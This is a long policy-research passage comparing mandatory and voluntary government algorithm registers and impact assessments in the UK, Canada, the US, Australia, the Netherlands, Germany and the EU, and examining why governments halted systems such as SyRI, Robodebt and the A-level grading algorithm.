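The sixth plan, for 2024 and 2025, had four commitments, on contracts, aid and two aspects of anti-corruption policy. The Cabinet Office's *The Sixth National Action Plan for Open Government (NAP6) 2024-25* (2023) explains how officials screened ideas for it. They wanted fewer but more ambitious commitments and had only a few months to draft them. Nine submissions concerned digital governance, including AI and the ATRS. The officials judged the theme ambitious and relevant but answered "No" on whether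 government was capable of working on it. They cited continuing work from the fifth plan and an existing digital strategy, and proposed to prepare the subject for the seventh plan.

That "No" dates from June 2023. Eight months later, the government ordered every department to report its algorithms, so it was evidently able to act on the subject. But officials lacked the capacity, or the wish, to develop a commitment with civil society on the OGP's timetable. As a result, the most important change in how British departments disclose their algorithms took place outside any action plan, and the IRM had no commitment to score.

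Demand from outside government has grown since then. A call for evidence on the seventh plan closed in May 2026 with 78 submissions containing 139 ideas. The Cabinet Office's *The Seventh National Action Plan for Open Government (NAP7)* (2026) reports that 19 of these ideas concerned algorithmic transparency, more than any topic except public participation and open data. People proposed strengthening the ATRS and giving the public a say when government buys AI. Campaigners had made similar proposals in their 2023 draft on technology purchases, as had the IRM in February.

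Officials found "compelling" evidence that civil society could help develop a commitment. They wrote "Maybe" for government capability because responsibility for information and digital policy is spread across several departments and agencies. They recommended exploring the theme further, which was the second-lowest of four grades. Two themes on public participation were ready to be drafted immediately, and officials thought contracts and open justice could follow after more preparation.

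The forum considered these recommendations on 8 July 2026. Themes that are not ready go back to preparation, according to the Cabinet Office's *Seventh UK National Action Plan for Open Government*. In early December 2026 that was still the latest published position on algorithms, although the United Kingdom had been due to become the OGP's government co-chair in October. Ministers had promised to publish the whole plan by the end of the year, but the government now plans to add commitments one at a time until the next election. Drafting usually takes three to twelve months, so a new commitment on algorithms is unlikely before 2027, more than three years after the last one expired.

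## Do governments disclose more when disclosure is mandatory?

Governments disclose more under a mandate, though many public bodies ignore the duty and others meet it with blank or copied answers. British departments had published about six records by May 2024, when the requirement to report their tools was only starting to take effect, and 105 by December 2025. In New Zealand, where officials only recommend impact assessments, Stats NZ knew of no agency that had published one. Both cases are evidence for mandates, but only on how much governments publish. Some studies of schemes elsewhere also checked whether the entries were complete and consistent.

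### How many countries have a duty

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 24 of 135 countries (18%) require disclosure of government AI: ten in Europe, six in Asia and Oceania, five in South and Central America, one in the Middle East, and Canada and the United States. None of the 39 African or eight Caribbean countries has such a requirement. But 58% of countries had adopted some framework on transparency in AI generally, so governments seem readier to make rules about AI transparency than to apply them to themselves.

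To build the index, Adams and colleagues recruited a researcher for each country to answer up to 382 questions using public evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. A separate team reviewed the answers. The index combines 38 indicators into a score out of 100, but the 18% is a simple count, so the weighting does not affect it. The project covered places where it could find suitable researchers, so the countries are not a random sample.

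The 18% probably overstates how many countries have a binding duty, because it counts any country that has adopted at least one framework covering the subject, and a framework can be a law, a policy, a strategy or a guideline. Brazil's evidence, for example, includes a handbook for civil servants on generative AI. An OECD survey cited in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) gives a better idea. Of 36 countries, 35 used AI in at least one area of government, but only three had mandatory lists of those uses. Another ten had lists that agencies could contribute to voluntarily.

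The index also leaves out a large binding duty, the registration requirement in the EU's AI Act. Adams and colleagues credited EU countries with EU-wide laws on ten indicators, but disclosure of government systems was not one of them, so the requirement does not raise the 18%.

### Canada: assess first, then publish

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages the federal public service, issued it as an internal mandate. Before deploying a system, departments must publish an impact assessment, a long questionnaire whose score places the system in one of four levels. Higher levels require stricter safeguards, such as expert review and a human making the final decision. The directive covers simple rules-based software as well as AI.

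Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making does not cover national security systems, software still in testing, or systems that departments developed or bought before April 2020. The Treasury Board decides how to respond to breaches, including failures to disclose, and can use any measure that federal financial law allows.

Departments have published dozens of assessments, but calculating a compliance rate would also require knowing how many systems should have an assessment. The federal AI register, first published in 2025, covers a much wider range of systems, but it does not easily provide that number. Das and Guha found that 44% of its entries were still in development, and an earlier study by Das and others found that the register emphasised technical capability and efficiency and revealed little about how officials use their judgement. Readers therefore cannot easily tell which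 systems help decide someone's case and which only summarise documents.

### The United States: many more entries, with shifting answers

The American disclosure requirement has a firmer legal basis. An executive order of December 2020 told federal agencies to list their uses of AI, and a statute, the Advancing American AI Act, later required the same. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) decides each year what agencies must report. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to list individual uses, and other laws let agencies withhold some details. Agencies are not fined for leaving a system out, so the pressure to comply comes from auditors, Congress and the press.

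Early compliance was poor. Researchers found in 2023 that roughly half or more of federal agencies had not published the inventories required of them. Later that year, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reviewed 20 inventories and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. The number of entries then grew from 710 in 2023 to 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. Some of that growth reflects wider use of AI rather than better reporting.

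Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, tracked individual entries over those three years. This was hard because OMB does not give systems permanent identifiers, and agencies often rename them. The researchers first matched entries with identical identifiers or titles. They then used software to propose further matches from titles, descriptions and offices, and reviewed the likely ones by hand. This gave them 1,332 pairs for 2024 and 2025. They compared answers only where the rules required an answer in both years, so they would not mistake the removal of a question for an agency's failure to answer it.

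In 2024, about one in five entries that should have explained who developed the system left the question blank, but fewer than 3% did in 2025. The gains and losses in disclosure came mostly from single agencies, however. For four questions that the researchers tracked, the Justice Department supplied 89% of the answers that newly appeared in 2025, and the Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 84% of those that disappeared. In 2024, Veterans Affairs described in detail the patient data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score, including race, sex and age, but its 2025 entry left those questions blank.

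The rules let agencies disclose less. In 2024, agencies had to answer extra questions about testing, monitoring and appeals for systems that could significantly affect people's rights or safety. In 2025, under a new administration, OMB replaced the rights and safety categories with a single "high-impact" category. Of 272 matched systems that had been in the earlier categories, 44 fell outside the new one, so agencies no longer had to answer the extra questions about them. An agency had to justify the change if it had presumed a system to be high-impact and then decided otherwise, but not if it simply labelled the system as not high-impact. Agencies took this second route for 28 systems and gave no explanation for 18 of them. Where OMB required a justification, the Justice Department used the same sentence, which repeated the official definition, in all 32 of its entries.

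Agencies also described the same tool inconsistently. Two offices listed PATTERN, which scores how likely prisoners are to reoffend, in 2025, but only one called it high-impact. The Department of Homeland Security's Hurricane Score helped decide how strictly to supervise people in immigration proceedings. In its 2024 entry, the department acknowledged a risk of bias and reported a process for appeals. In 2025 it mentioned only the risk of false positives and reported that the law ruled out an appeal, without explaining either change. It retired the tool in July 2026.

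Even for high-impact systems already in use, agencies left the question about potential impacts blank in 45% of cases, and nearly all of the blanks came from Veterans Affairs. Fewer than one in five entries reported that the agency had established training for the system's operators.

These findings come from agencies' public answers, so they cannot show whether practice got better or worse. The matching may also have missed renamed systems. Still, many of these problems are visible only because OMB required agencies to answer the same questions twice. In a voluntary scheme, a blank might mean only that an agency had chosen not to take part.

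### Australia: a statement from each agency

Australia's disclosure requirement is much less specific. A government policy of August 2024, revised in December 2025, requires each non-corporate Commonwealth entity (roughly, the federal departments and the agencies that are legally part of the state) to publish a statement on how it uses AI. The defence portfolio and the national intelligence agencies are exempt. The policy is an internal mandate, and *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (Pan, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes no penalty for bodies that publish nothing.

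Pan and colleagues searched the websites of 173 bodies in November 2025, more than a year after the policy came out, and found statements from 101 (58%). The true rate may be higher. Their list came from a government directory that also includes corporate bodies, which the policy encourages but does not require to publish. If the list included corporate bodies without statements, they would count as failures even though they had broken no rule. The search also missed any statement with an unusual title.

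The statements are short, with a median of 498 words, and describe an agency's approach rather than listing its systems. All 101 refer to the rules the agency follows, and 92% mention some kind of monitoring, but only 74% address effects on the public and 41% define AI. Many agencies promise that a human makes the final decision but generally don't explain how that person reviews the software's output or how often they overrule it.

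The definition of AI also excludes important software. The Australian Taxation Office says it does not consider rules-based analytics AI. Pan and colleagues point out that a rule learned from data can carry the same flaws as the model it came from, even after officials turn it into a fixed formula. Canada's directive would apply to any software that helps make decisions about a person.

The researchers also asked GPT-5 to judge whether the 101 statements followed the government's guidance on plain language, and none passed the test for simple words. This is weak evidence because the researchers checked only ten of the model's ratings against a human's, but a standard readability formula also suggested that a reader would need some university education to follow a typical statement. A resident trying to find out whether software affected their pension would learn little from one.

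### The Netherlands and Germany: large registers without a firm duty

Adams and colleagues name the Netherlands among their best examples of countries that require disclosure, because its Open Government Act gives the public a right to official information, including information about algorithms. However, this right does not require public bodies to enter each algorithm in the national register. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, treat the standard for Dutch entries as voluntary, which seems more accurate. The Act has exceptions, including for state security, but a public body can leave an algorithm off the register without invoking one.

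The Dutch register opened in December 2022 and grew from 109 algorithms in April 2023 to 1,507 entries in the summer of 2026, by Das and Guha's count. This growth is the strongest evidence that governments can disclose without a legal duty, though it does not show how many public bodies took part. A 2024 study by Esther Nieuwenhuizen, summarised by Peljto and colleagues, found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. Only 5% of entries included an assessment of effects on fundamental rights. Watchdogs and campaigners found the information of limited use, but registration made civil servants consider whether a system was justified and what its legal basis was.

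Germany has no federal register. Its closest equivalent is the Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten (marketplace of AI possibilities), a voluntary site where federal bodies share information about their AI. It opened in January 2025 with 46 systems in use. By May 2026 it listed 115 in use and 205 at other stages, from planning to retirement.

Peljto and colleagues tested the marketplace and a second site, mainly covering research and industry, against a 2025 proposal for a national register. They turned the proposal's goals into a checklist and marked each item as met, partly met, unmet or impossible to judge from outside. Both sites did reasonably well on basic facts, such as a system's purpose. The second site published nothing on risks. The marketplace gave a risk category but no detail, and its fields for data protection assessments were empty for every system the researchers analysed. The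 checklist is more useful for finding gaps than for scoring the sites because it gives trivial and serious gaps equal weight. For example, a missing logo counts as much as a missing rights assessment.

### The European Union's registration duty

The EU's AI Act will soon require public authorities in the EU to register their use of most high-risk AI systems in an EU database before they start. If a system's supplier has not registered it, the authority must not use it. This goes further than any of the five national schemes, because a missing entry makes the use itself unlawful. Each member state decides whether its own authorities can be fined for a breach.

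The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026 under the Act as passed in 2024, but it has been postponed. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 December 2027 for the uses that matter most to governments, such as deciding on benefits. Authorities have until August 2030 to comply for systems they already use by then, unless the design changes significantly. Officials who want to avoid the register for a few more years have a reason to deploy systems before the new deadline.

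The Act has two other large gaps. Systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that the public can't see. The Act also applies only to what it defines as AI. According to Peljto and colleagues, the Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give linear and logistic regression, two simple statistical methods, as examples of what falls outside the definition. An agency can build an effective fraud score with either.

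### Comparing like with like

| Scheme | Coverage | Detail | Accuracy | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's assessments | Software that helps decide about people; compliance rate unknown | Long risk questionnaire for each system | Departments assess themselves | Before deployment |
| US inventories | 3,611 uses in 2025 | Wide range of questions, about 55% answered | Auditors found errors or gaps in 15 of 20 inventories in 2023 | 45% of entries in development |
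| Australia's statements | 101 found for 173 bodies | About 500 words for each body | Not compared with practice | Not tied to any system's launch |
| Dutch register | 1,507 entries, but over half of municipalities absent in a 2024 study | About 84% of fields filled | Public bodies describe themselves | 91% of entries already in use |
| German marketplace (voluntary) | 115 federal systems in use | Basic facts, little on risk | No public information on checks | 205 further entries, from planned to retired |

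The US and Dutch figures on detail and timing come from Das and Guha, who collected 8,368 records from registers covering 72 countries and sorted their contents into 23 common fields, such as a system's purpose. Every register gave a name and a responsible organisation. Only the American register had a field for appeals, and only the American and Dutch registers had one for risks.

Completion rates alone are a misleading measure of detail, because a government can reach a perfect rate by asking for very little. Argentina's register has five of the 23 fields and fills them all, while the American inventory has 21 and fills 55% on average. A typical American entry therefore has 11 or 12 answers, more than twice as many as an Argentine one.

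Coverage is harder to compare, because the number of entries depends on the size of the government and on how it counts. American agencies, for example, report common commercial tools in a separate file, where 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot but did not have to explain what staff used it for. Pan and colleagues found that many Australian agencies also listed Copilot as a main use of AI, and they argue that the risk now lies in the everyday choices of staff, such as using it to draft policy. Lists of systems cover these choices poorly, even when the lists are mandatory.

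Another way to test coverage is to compare a government's register with an outside list. Das and Guha did this with Public Sector Tech Watch, a European collection of government technology projects. They could match only nine of its 168 Dutch records to the Dutch register, and only six of its 135 British records to the British one. For Norway, they matched 48 of 65. The low figures don't prove that governments hid anything, since the outside list includes many pilots, the same project may have different names, and the British disclosure duty doesn't cover councils or police forces. But they are a good reason to doubt that any official register, including a mandatory one, is close to complete.

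Accuracy is the weakest point everywhere. Even under a mandate, the agency that runs a system nearly always writes the entry. But a mandate gives outsiders a standard to check disclosures against. Because the rules specified what an inventory should contain, the American auditors could report that 15 fell short. Pan and colleagues could list the agencies that had not published, because the policy named those required to. New Zealand's charter lets each agency decide which of its software counts, so nobody can say what share is missing.

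A register entry that appears after deployment comes too late to influence the purchase. Canada's directive and the AI Act both require action before deployment. The Dutch standard allows early entries but doesn't require them, which helps explain why so few Dutch entries concern systems in development. The German proposal that Peljto and colleagues used would leave out planned systems to keep the register relevant to the public. This seems a mistake if the aim is to constrain the state, since a tenants' group can do more about a fraud score before the city signs the contract.

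### Do voluntary schemes prepare the ground for mandates?

Supporters of soft law often argue that voluntary schemes lead to binding ones. A trial lets officials test a template and train staff. It also shows ministers that disclosure does little harm, which makes a mandatory rule easier to accept. Britain is the best example, since departments piloted its reporting standard for two years before the government made it mandatory. The EU's AI Act also followed voluntary ethics guidelines, which an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019.

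Even the British case is ambiguous. Ministers' own advisers recommended a duty to disclose in 2020, but ministers chose a voluntary standard. Piloting the standard may have improved its template, but it also let the government delay the duty for more than three years. Other governments skipped the voluntary stage. Canada went straight to a binding directive on assessments. In the United States, researchers counted 157 uses of AI at 64 of 142 federal agencies in 2020, and the executive order came that December.

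The opposite worry is that voluntary commitments replace binding rules. Vilas Dhar, who heads a foundation that funds work on AI, argues in a foreword to the index that the pressure to protect people can fade once nearly every government can point to a commitment. New Zealand fits this argument, since its charter is still voluntary after six years and the government has dropped algorithms from its latest action plan.

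The index gives some idea of how often non-binding rules become binding. Adams and colleagues compared 130 countries with their own assessments from the first edition in 2024. They recorded 76 gains in enforceability, cases where a country acquired binding rules on one of the index's topics, and the AI Act accounted for 51 of them. Countries in the Global South had adopted many new frameworks, but they made only nine of the gains, and 78% of their frameworks were non-binding. If non-binding rules regularly became binding, we would expect more gains, spread across many countries. Two years is a short time for a law to develop, however, so some guidelines from 2024 may still become statutes.

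Voluntary schemes might also help by spreading a common method from one country to the next. Das and Guha tested something close to this by comparing the fields in each pair of registers. Registers adopted within two years of each other were only slightly more alike than the rest, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Governments seem to design their registers largely on their own, or at least to adapt other governments' designs heavily, so one country's voluntary scheme does not automatically give others a model for a mandate.

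There is even less evidence that mandates began as OGP commitments. In 2016, France passed the Digital Republic Act, which required public bodies to publish the rules behind their main algorithms, two years before its first action-plan commitment on the subject. Australia's action plan for 2024 and 2025 put transparency in automated decision-making first, and the policy requiring statements came out in August 2024. The two overlap too closely for the dates to show which led to the other. The Dutch commitment of 2020 led to a new impact assessment but not, by the OGP's account, to a duty to use it.

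Canada is the strongest candidate, because the OGP counts its directive among the partnership's reforms. But the directive took effect in April 2019, early in the OGP's work on algorithms, when only a handful of members had made any commitments on the subject. It may have grown out of the open-government process, or officials may have already been preparing it and then added it to the plan. The OGP's classification isn't enough to tell which happened.

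Canada shows that a mandate can influence a voluntary commitment. Its current action plan includes a second version of the federal AI register, due by the end of 2026. This would add a public list of systems to a directive that has been binding for seven years. Das and colleagues warn that the new version could overwrite the old one, as each American inventory has overwritten its predecessor, unless officials give every system a permanent identifier and record what they change.

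## What has made governments stop or change an AI system?

Governments have stopped many automated systems, usually under pressure from courts, auditors, journalists or protesters, or because officials concluded that a system did not work. Voluntary commitments rarely appear in the record. A published entry or assessment constrains a state only if somebody acts on it, so this section starts with systems that governments dropped or had to defend and identifies who made them do so.

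### Six systems

The Dutch social affairs ministry introduced SyRI (System Risk Indication) in 2014. It combined different agencies' records on people's work, taxes, housing, benefits and debts to select people for fraud investigators to look at. Civil rights groups and a trade union federation sued, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that Dutch courts apply. The court stopped the system partly because the government had kept the risk model secret, so outsiders could not check how it worked. The Netherlands introduced its impact assessment for algorithms and its national register after the ruling.

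In Britain, Home Office software sorted visa applications into red, amber and green, partly by nationality, and staff gave the red ones more scrutiny. Government inspectors had described the tool in public reports, but it stayed in use until two campaign groups, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, challenged it in court as discriminatory. The Home Office dropped it in August 2020, before a judge ruled. Britain introduced its reporting standard for algorithms more than a year later.

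The government also dropped the A-level grading algorithm in the same month. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used each school's past results to adjust teachers' predictions, and it lowered almost 40% of them. A strong pupil at a school with a weak record could lose a university place, while very small classes, which are more common in private schools, kept their teachers' predictions. Pupils protested, lawyers threatened to sue, and the government abandoned the grades after four days. Ofqual had consulted the public in the spring and published a long technical report on results day. Statisticians used the report to explain what had gone wrong, but pupils already had their grades. Redden and Grant argue in *Learning from cancelled systems* that the case exposed worries about biased algorithms well beyond education.

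Australia's Robodebt scheme took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with what they had reported to the welfare agency each fortnight. Someone who worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six therefore appeared to have underreported their income. Officials demanded repayment unless the person could prove them wrong. The scheme ran for years despite official reviews, press coverage and campaigning. The government stopped relying on averaged income in November 2019, the same month it conceded a test case brought by Victoria Legal Aid. Australia published two open-government action plans while the scheme was running, but neither stopped it.

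The Dutch probation service uses algorithms to assess whether prisoners and people in pre-trial custody are likely to reoffend, in about 44,000 cases a year. In February 2026, justice ministry inspectors published a report criticising these algorithms as full of errors (DutchNews.nl, 2026). The inspectors were working on a wider study of government algorithms, which followed scandals over childcare benefits and student loans. The service's director called the findings "very confrontational" and said much needed to be done to ensure that staff used the algorithms correctly, but this was not a decision to stop using them. The national register had been open for more than three years by then, but the errors became a public issue only after the inspection.

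The sixth system is the Hurricane Score, an immigration supervision tool that the US Department of Homeland Security retired in July 2026. In this case, disclosure did come first, through the department's inconsistent entries in the federal AI inventory. But the inventory is mandatory, and the order of events does not show that the entries led to the retirement. Agencies also drop tools because a contract ends or a replacement arrives.

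In the three cases that went to court, the claimants relied on binding law: a human rights convention, equality law and social security law. The A-level algorithm was dropped because of political pressure, when lawsuits were also imminent. No voluntary commitment on algorithms played a visible part in any of the six cases.

### Why governments stopped 61 systems

In a more systematic search for *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) found 61 systems that governments in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had paused, cancelled or banned, more than half of them in North America. They asked experts in each country for examples, searched the press and official documents, and studied 12 cases in depth. They recorded every factor behind each decision, so one system can appear in several rows.

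| Factor in the decision | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about whether it worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action, including local bans | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a public body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
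| Other | 5 |
| Company withdrew the system | 3 |

None of the named categories in Redden and colleagues' table is a voluntary commitment, a register or an impact assessment. This is limited evidence against soft law, because little soft law on algorithms existed in 2020. The team finished its primary research in September 2020, the month in which, according to Peljto and colleagues, Amsterdam and Helsinki became the first cities to publish registers. Redden and colleagues also found that the press had often revealed that a trial or working system existed. A complete register could disclose this instead. Their table probably overstates the influence of press coverage, because cancellations that made the news were easier for them to find than quiet ones.

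The most common factor is the discovery that a tool doesn't work. Voluntary safeguards can play a larger role here because officials can learn this from a trial or an outside evaluation, without a court order. For example, police in the German state of Baden-Württemberg tried out PRECOBS, a system that predicted where crimes would happen. The state invited an independent review, which informed its decision to give the system up.

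Amsterdam is a more recent example, which journalists described in detail in 2025. The city built a model to choose which welfare applications to investigate, tested it for bias, and consulted a council that represents benefit claimants. In a live pilot in 2023, the model still treated some groups unfairly and did no better than caseworkers, so the city dropped it. These two cases come closest to showing that a voluntary safeguard changed what a government deployed. In both, the government acted on test results it had asked for, before the tool was in routine use.

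Officials stopped 31 of the 61 systems after they were in use, and only 12 during development or a pilot. The other 18 cases were pre-emptive bans or moratoria, mostly on facial recognition. Of the 31 systems in use, 17 had drawn critical media coverage, and 18 were stopped at least partly because of an official review or a legal challenge.

### How a promise could help someone else

A promise that never stopped a system directly could still have helped others stop one. Campaigners can quote it against a ministry, just as RNZ, in its report on New Zealand's welfare ministry, could cite the ministry's signature on the Algorithm Charter. Officials and critics who met while drafting a plan can work together on issues outside it. Lawyers can use published information as evidence. A government that has consulted people on one subject may find it harder to exclude them from decisions on the next.

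These are the process effects that Berliner and colleagues credit to OGP membership even where governments keep few promises. They looked for such effects because the record of commitments disappointed them. Of 781 commitments in plans adopted from 2012 to 2014, 36.5% were both ambitious and at least substantially complete, which they consider low for promises that governments choose themselves. (Global Integrity's lower count of 21% also required that a commitment be relevant to open government.) However, governments completed 67% of the ambitious commitments and 68% of the others, so in those years they did not break the harder promises more often.

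Their best evidence is Mexico's transparency law of 2015, which was not a commitment in any action plan. The Mexican Senate drafted it with the three main parties and several civil society coalitions, which included members of the country's OGP group. Early in 2015 the president's office asked for more than 80 late changes that would have weakened the draft. Mexico then held the OGP's rotating chair and was due to host its summit that October. The country's OGP group protested through the body that ran Mexico's membership, and the two civil society co-chairs of the OGP's international steering committee published a statement criticising the changes. Mexican media treated the statement as an international rebuke. Only three of the changes survived, and the law received the highest score at the time on an international rating of such laws.

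The case shows how campaigners can use a text and a network together. The groups had a seat in a formal body, allies abroad, and a government that cared about its reputation that year. But a constitutional reform had already required a new law, and Mexican campaigners had worked on transparency for years. One participant told the researchers that the new way of working "didn't start with OGP", though the partnership gave it a framework and a vocabulary. Berliner and colleagues argue that many of the changes would not have happened without the OGP, or not in the same form, but they do not credit it alone. Their evidence is strongest for the reversal of the late changes, because they can trace the protest from the letter to the headlines. It is weaker for the general claim of a new political culture, which rests largely on interviews with 12 people from civil society, government and the OGP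 itself.

Several interviewees praised being included in the meetings, which one compared to steroids for civil society. Another dismissed the IRM's reports as "always six months or a year too late". If these views are typical, the meetings help civil society more than the reports do.

In Mexico's spyware scandal, the government's targets included people from the OGP coalition. The groups walked out, which made the front pages, and refused to return without a credible investigation. Leaving was the strongest power the process gave them, and the government's work on its remaining commitments stagnated. Membership had helped campaigners defend a transparency law, but it did not stop the state from spying on its partners.

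Piotrowski, Berliner and Ingrams's book *The power of partnership in open government* distinguishes direct from indirect influence across the whole partnership. Extending the argument to AI would require tracing a halted or altered system back through a similar chain of letters, meetings and allies. None of the six cases above has such a history on record.

### Who can use a register?

One study has closely tested the idea that a published record could support a lawsuit. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examined the register of an unnamed Dutch city. Its case was Avola, software that applies the written rules on welfare eligibility and advises caseworkers, who make the final decision. The eight participants were city staff, employees of the municipal ombudsman (who handles residents' complaints) and people from two campaign groups, so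 the study provides little evidence about how ordinary residents read a register.

The researchers first drew a map of the system from the register entry and other public documents. In workshops, six of the participants then marked up large paper copies to show what was missing. City staff added the political bodies that approve the software. Campaigners added complaint routes that the register had left out, and asked whether anyone had updated the risk assessments since the software last changed. Ombudsman staff added least and wanted to know what happened to the person applying for benefits. One of them said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power".

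The entry listed a data protection assessment and a fundamental rights assessment, each marked only as "yes". The Netherlands had promised the rights assessment in its 2020 action plan, so this is a rare example of an OGP commitment in use at a welfare office. The city let the researchers read the completed form. Under the question about which error measures officials had used to evaluate the software, the answer was that errors did happen, but too rarely to quantify. The researchers found no evidence of a rights violation, but they concluded that an ombudsman or campaign group might be unable to build a credible court case even after obtaining the form through an information request.

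One tool in one city is too little evidence to judge how useful registers are, and the city's openness to scrutiny suggests that it takes the matter more seriously than most. But the finding fits with the low opinion that Dutch watchdogs had of the registers, which Nieuwenhuizen (2025) reported in *Algorithm Registers* after interviewing 27 people who fill in registers or might use them to hold government to account. Nieuwenhuizen also found that public bodies were selective about what they disclosed. Peljto and colleagues cite research that found the same selectivity in the early Amsterdam and Helsinki registers, which listed mostly uncontroversial software and left out sensitive areas such as welfare fraud and predictive policing, where a lawsuit would be most likely.

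Registers seem to be more useful to the people who fill them in, which is why Nieuwenhuizen calls them a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". An official at the Dutch competition regulator told NL Digital Government, a government website, that the national register had prompted the agency to update and expand its internal list of algorithms and to ask whether they were up to standard. That is a change in procedure, and the regulator had an interest in presenting it well. It would become a constraint if the agency found that an algorithm fell short and then fixed or dropped it.

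### What research has measured

The OGP published, and may have commissioned, a review of whether algorithmic transparency has any effect. For *State of the Evidence*, Valderrama, Hermosilla and Garrido (2023) searched three academic databases for work in English and Spanish from 2015 to 2022. Removing duplicates and filtering for empirical work on the public sector cut more than 10,000 results to 25 documents. Web searches and reference lists brought the total to 41, including 19 from the United States, 16 from Europe and three from Latin America. The researchers concluded that little is known about the effects of algorithmic transparency. Most of the work explains how to disclose information or how much governments disclose, and very little examines what happens after disclosure.

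The studies that did measure an effect mostly measured trust. In a Dutch survey experiment, 897 people read about a rejected visa application and a possible welfare fraud case. They trusted the decision more when the algorithm came with an explanation. But in an experiment with 200 people sorting film reviews, participants trusted the software less when it showed which words had influenced its judgement or how confident it was, even when it was right. They also made more mistakes.

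Trust is the wrong measure of whether a register constrains governments, because a register could raise trust by reassuring people about a harmful fraud score, or lower it by alarming them enough to demand the score's removal. Valderrama and colleagues similarly criticize researchers for tending to assume that trust is good, when disclosure might rightly show that a system does not deserve it.

The reviewers found no study of what audits or impact assessments lead to in the public sector. The nearest evidence concerns private companies. In 2018, researchers published an audit of facial analysis software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, which misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than other people. A year later, all three companies had released new versions with fewer errors, and the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Two companies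 that the first audit had not covered did much worse. The comparison is small and cannot prove that the audit caused the improvement, but it includes measurements from before and after the audit and a group that was not audited, both of which studies of government lack. The effect may not carry over to government, because the audit named companies that could lose customers, and a benefits office has none to lose.

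### The systems that nobody bought

A count of halted systems leaves out every system that a government decided not to buy. Suppose a housing department wants a score that predicts which tenants will fall behind on rent, but drops the idea when its lawyer points out that it would have to list the score publicly and explain it. If that happens often, open-government commitments may be constraining states a great deal without leaving any record of it. In their own research, Redden and colleagues found it hard to learn where systems were running, and harder still to learn where officials had decided against one.

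Such deterrence is plausible. Another study in the OGP's review reports interviews with 16 people from British police forces and their suppliers, held while the national reporting standard was still voluntary. Some expected the standard to make new tools more costly or complicated to adopt, and there was concern that it would discourage innovation. These were predictions from people who had reason to complain about paperwork. If they are right, the standard could deter useful tools as well as harmful ones, since a cautious manager may drop whichever project requires the most paperwork.

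Researchers could search procurement records for tenders that an agency cancelled or rewrote to demand more disclosure, and could ask suppliers which bids they had abandoned. Since 2017, a Seattle ordinance has required the city to publish a list of technologies in use or at any stage of procurement, and to get council approval before a purchase. A researcher could follow each entry and ask why some never reached a contract. Because the ordinance is binding, the results would have to be compared with those from a city that had only made a promise.

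Rejected proposals are another source of evidence. An official told NL Digital Government that Amsterdam's quality checks for its departments' digital projects begin with the question "should we even want to do this?" If the city recorded and published the cases where the answer was no, along with the reasons, outsiders could see whether a commitment, a budget or a legal concern had stopped the project. Most schemes miss these cases. Canada requires departments to publish an assessment before they deploy a system, so a project dropped because of its assessment may leave no public record.

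Researchers could also check whether agencies that signed New Zealand's charter later bought fewer high-risk tools than similar agencies that did not. However, agencies that planned to buy such tools may have been less willing to sign.

Until someone does this work, the size of the unseen effect is a matter of judgement, but there are reasons to think it is modest. Managers have little to fear from ignoring a promise that other agencies ignore without consequence. Officials also have good reason to publicise a tool they turned down on principle, yet the 2021 review of New Zealand's charter reported no agency that had refused a system because of the charter, although it did record agencies choosing simpler models.

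## What happens when a government loses interest or leaves?

A commitment that changes how officials buy or use software also has to outlast the ministers who approved it. The OGP can do little to ensure this, because its penalties mostly concern how a government takes part, not whether it keeps its promises. *OGP Clarifies Suspension Process in Revised Articles* (2012) describes an early rule that let the steering committee discipline a member after three years for acting against the OGP process or the member's own commitments. Even then, the committee seemed unlikely to use this power, because discipline clashed with the founding idea of voluntary promises.

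### What the OGP can do to a member

Until February 2026, the penalties came in three steps, which the Open Government Partnership set out on its page about procedural reviews:

1. OGP staff found that a government had acted "contrary to process" and published a letter saying so. The usual grounds were a new plan more than a year late or missed consultation requirements. The letter cost the government some embarrassment.
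2. After such findings in two consecutive plan cycles, the government went under procedural review. Its name appeared on a public list, and it could not stand for a post in the OGP's governance, such as a steering committee seat. Staff gave it extra help.
3. After three years without a plan, the steering committee could declare the government inactive. It still could not stand for posts, and the committee could set conditions for its return or require it to withdraw.

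The letters are too common to embarrass governments much. The OGP sent them to about 20 governments in 2022 and about 20 in 2023, roughly a quarter of its members each year. Canada, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden all received one. The OGP rarely expels a member, but it declared Trinidad and Tobago inactive in December 2018 and ended its membership the following year.

The United Kingdom is the best example of a penalty that seems to have worked. In February 2021 the OGP placed Britain, one of its founders, under review for breaking the consultation rules. Ministers still weakened the plan Britain was drafting at the time. The OGP sent another letter in August 2022 and passed a resolution on the case that December. Officials drafted the sixth plan the next year, and both sides later praised the process. The OGP ended the review in July 2025, almost four and a half years after opening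 it.

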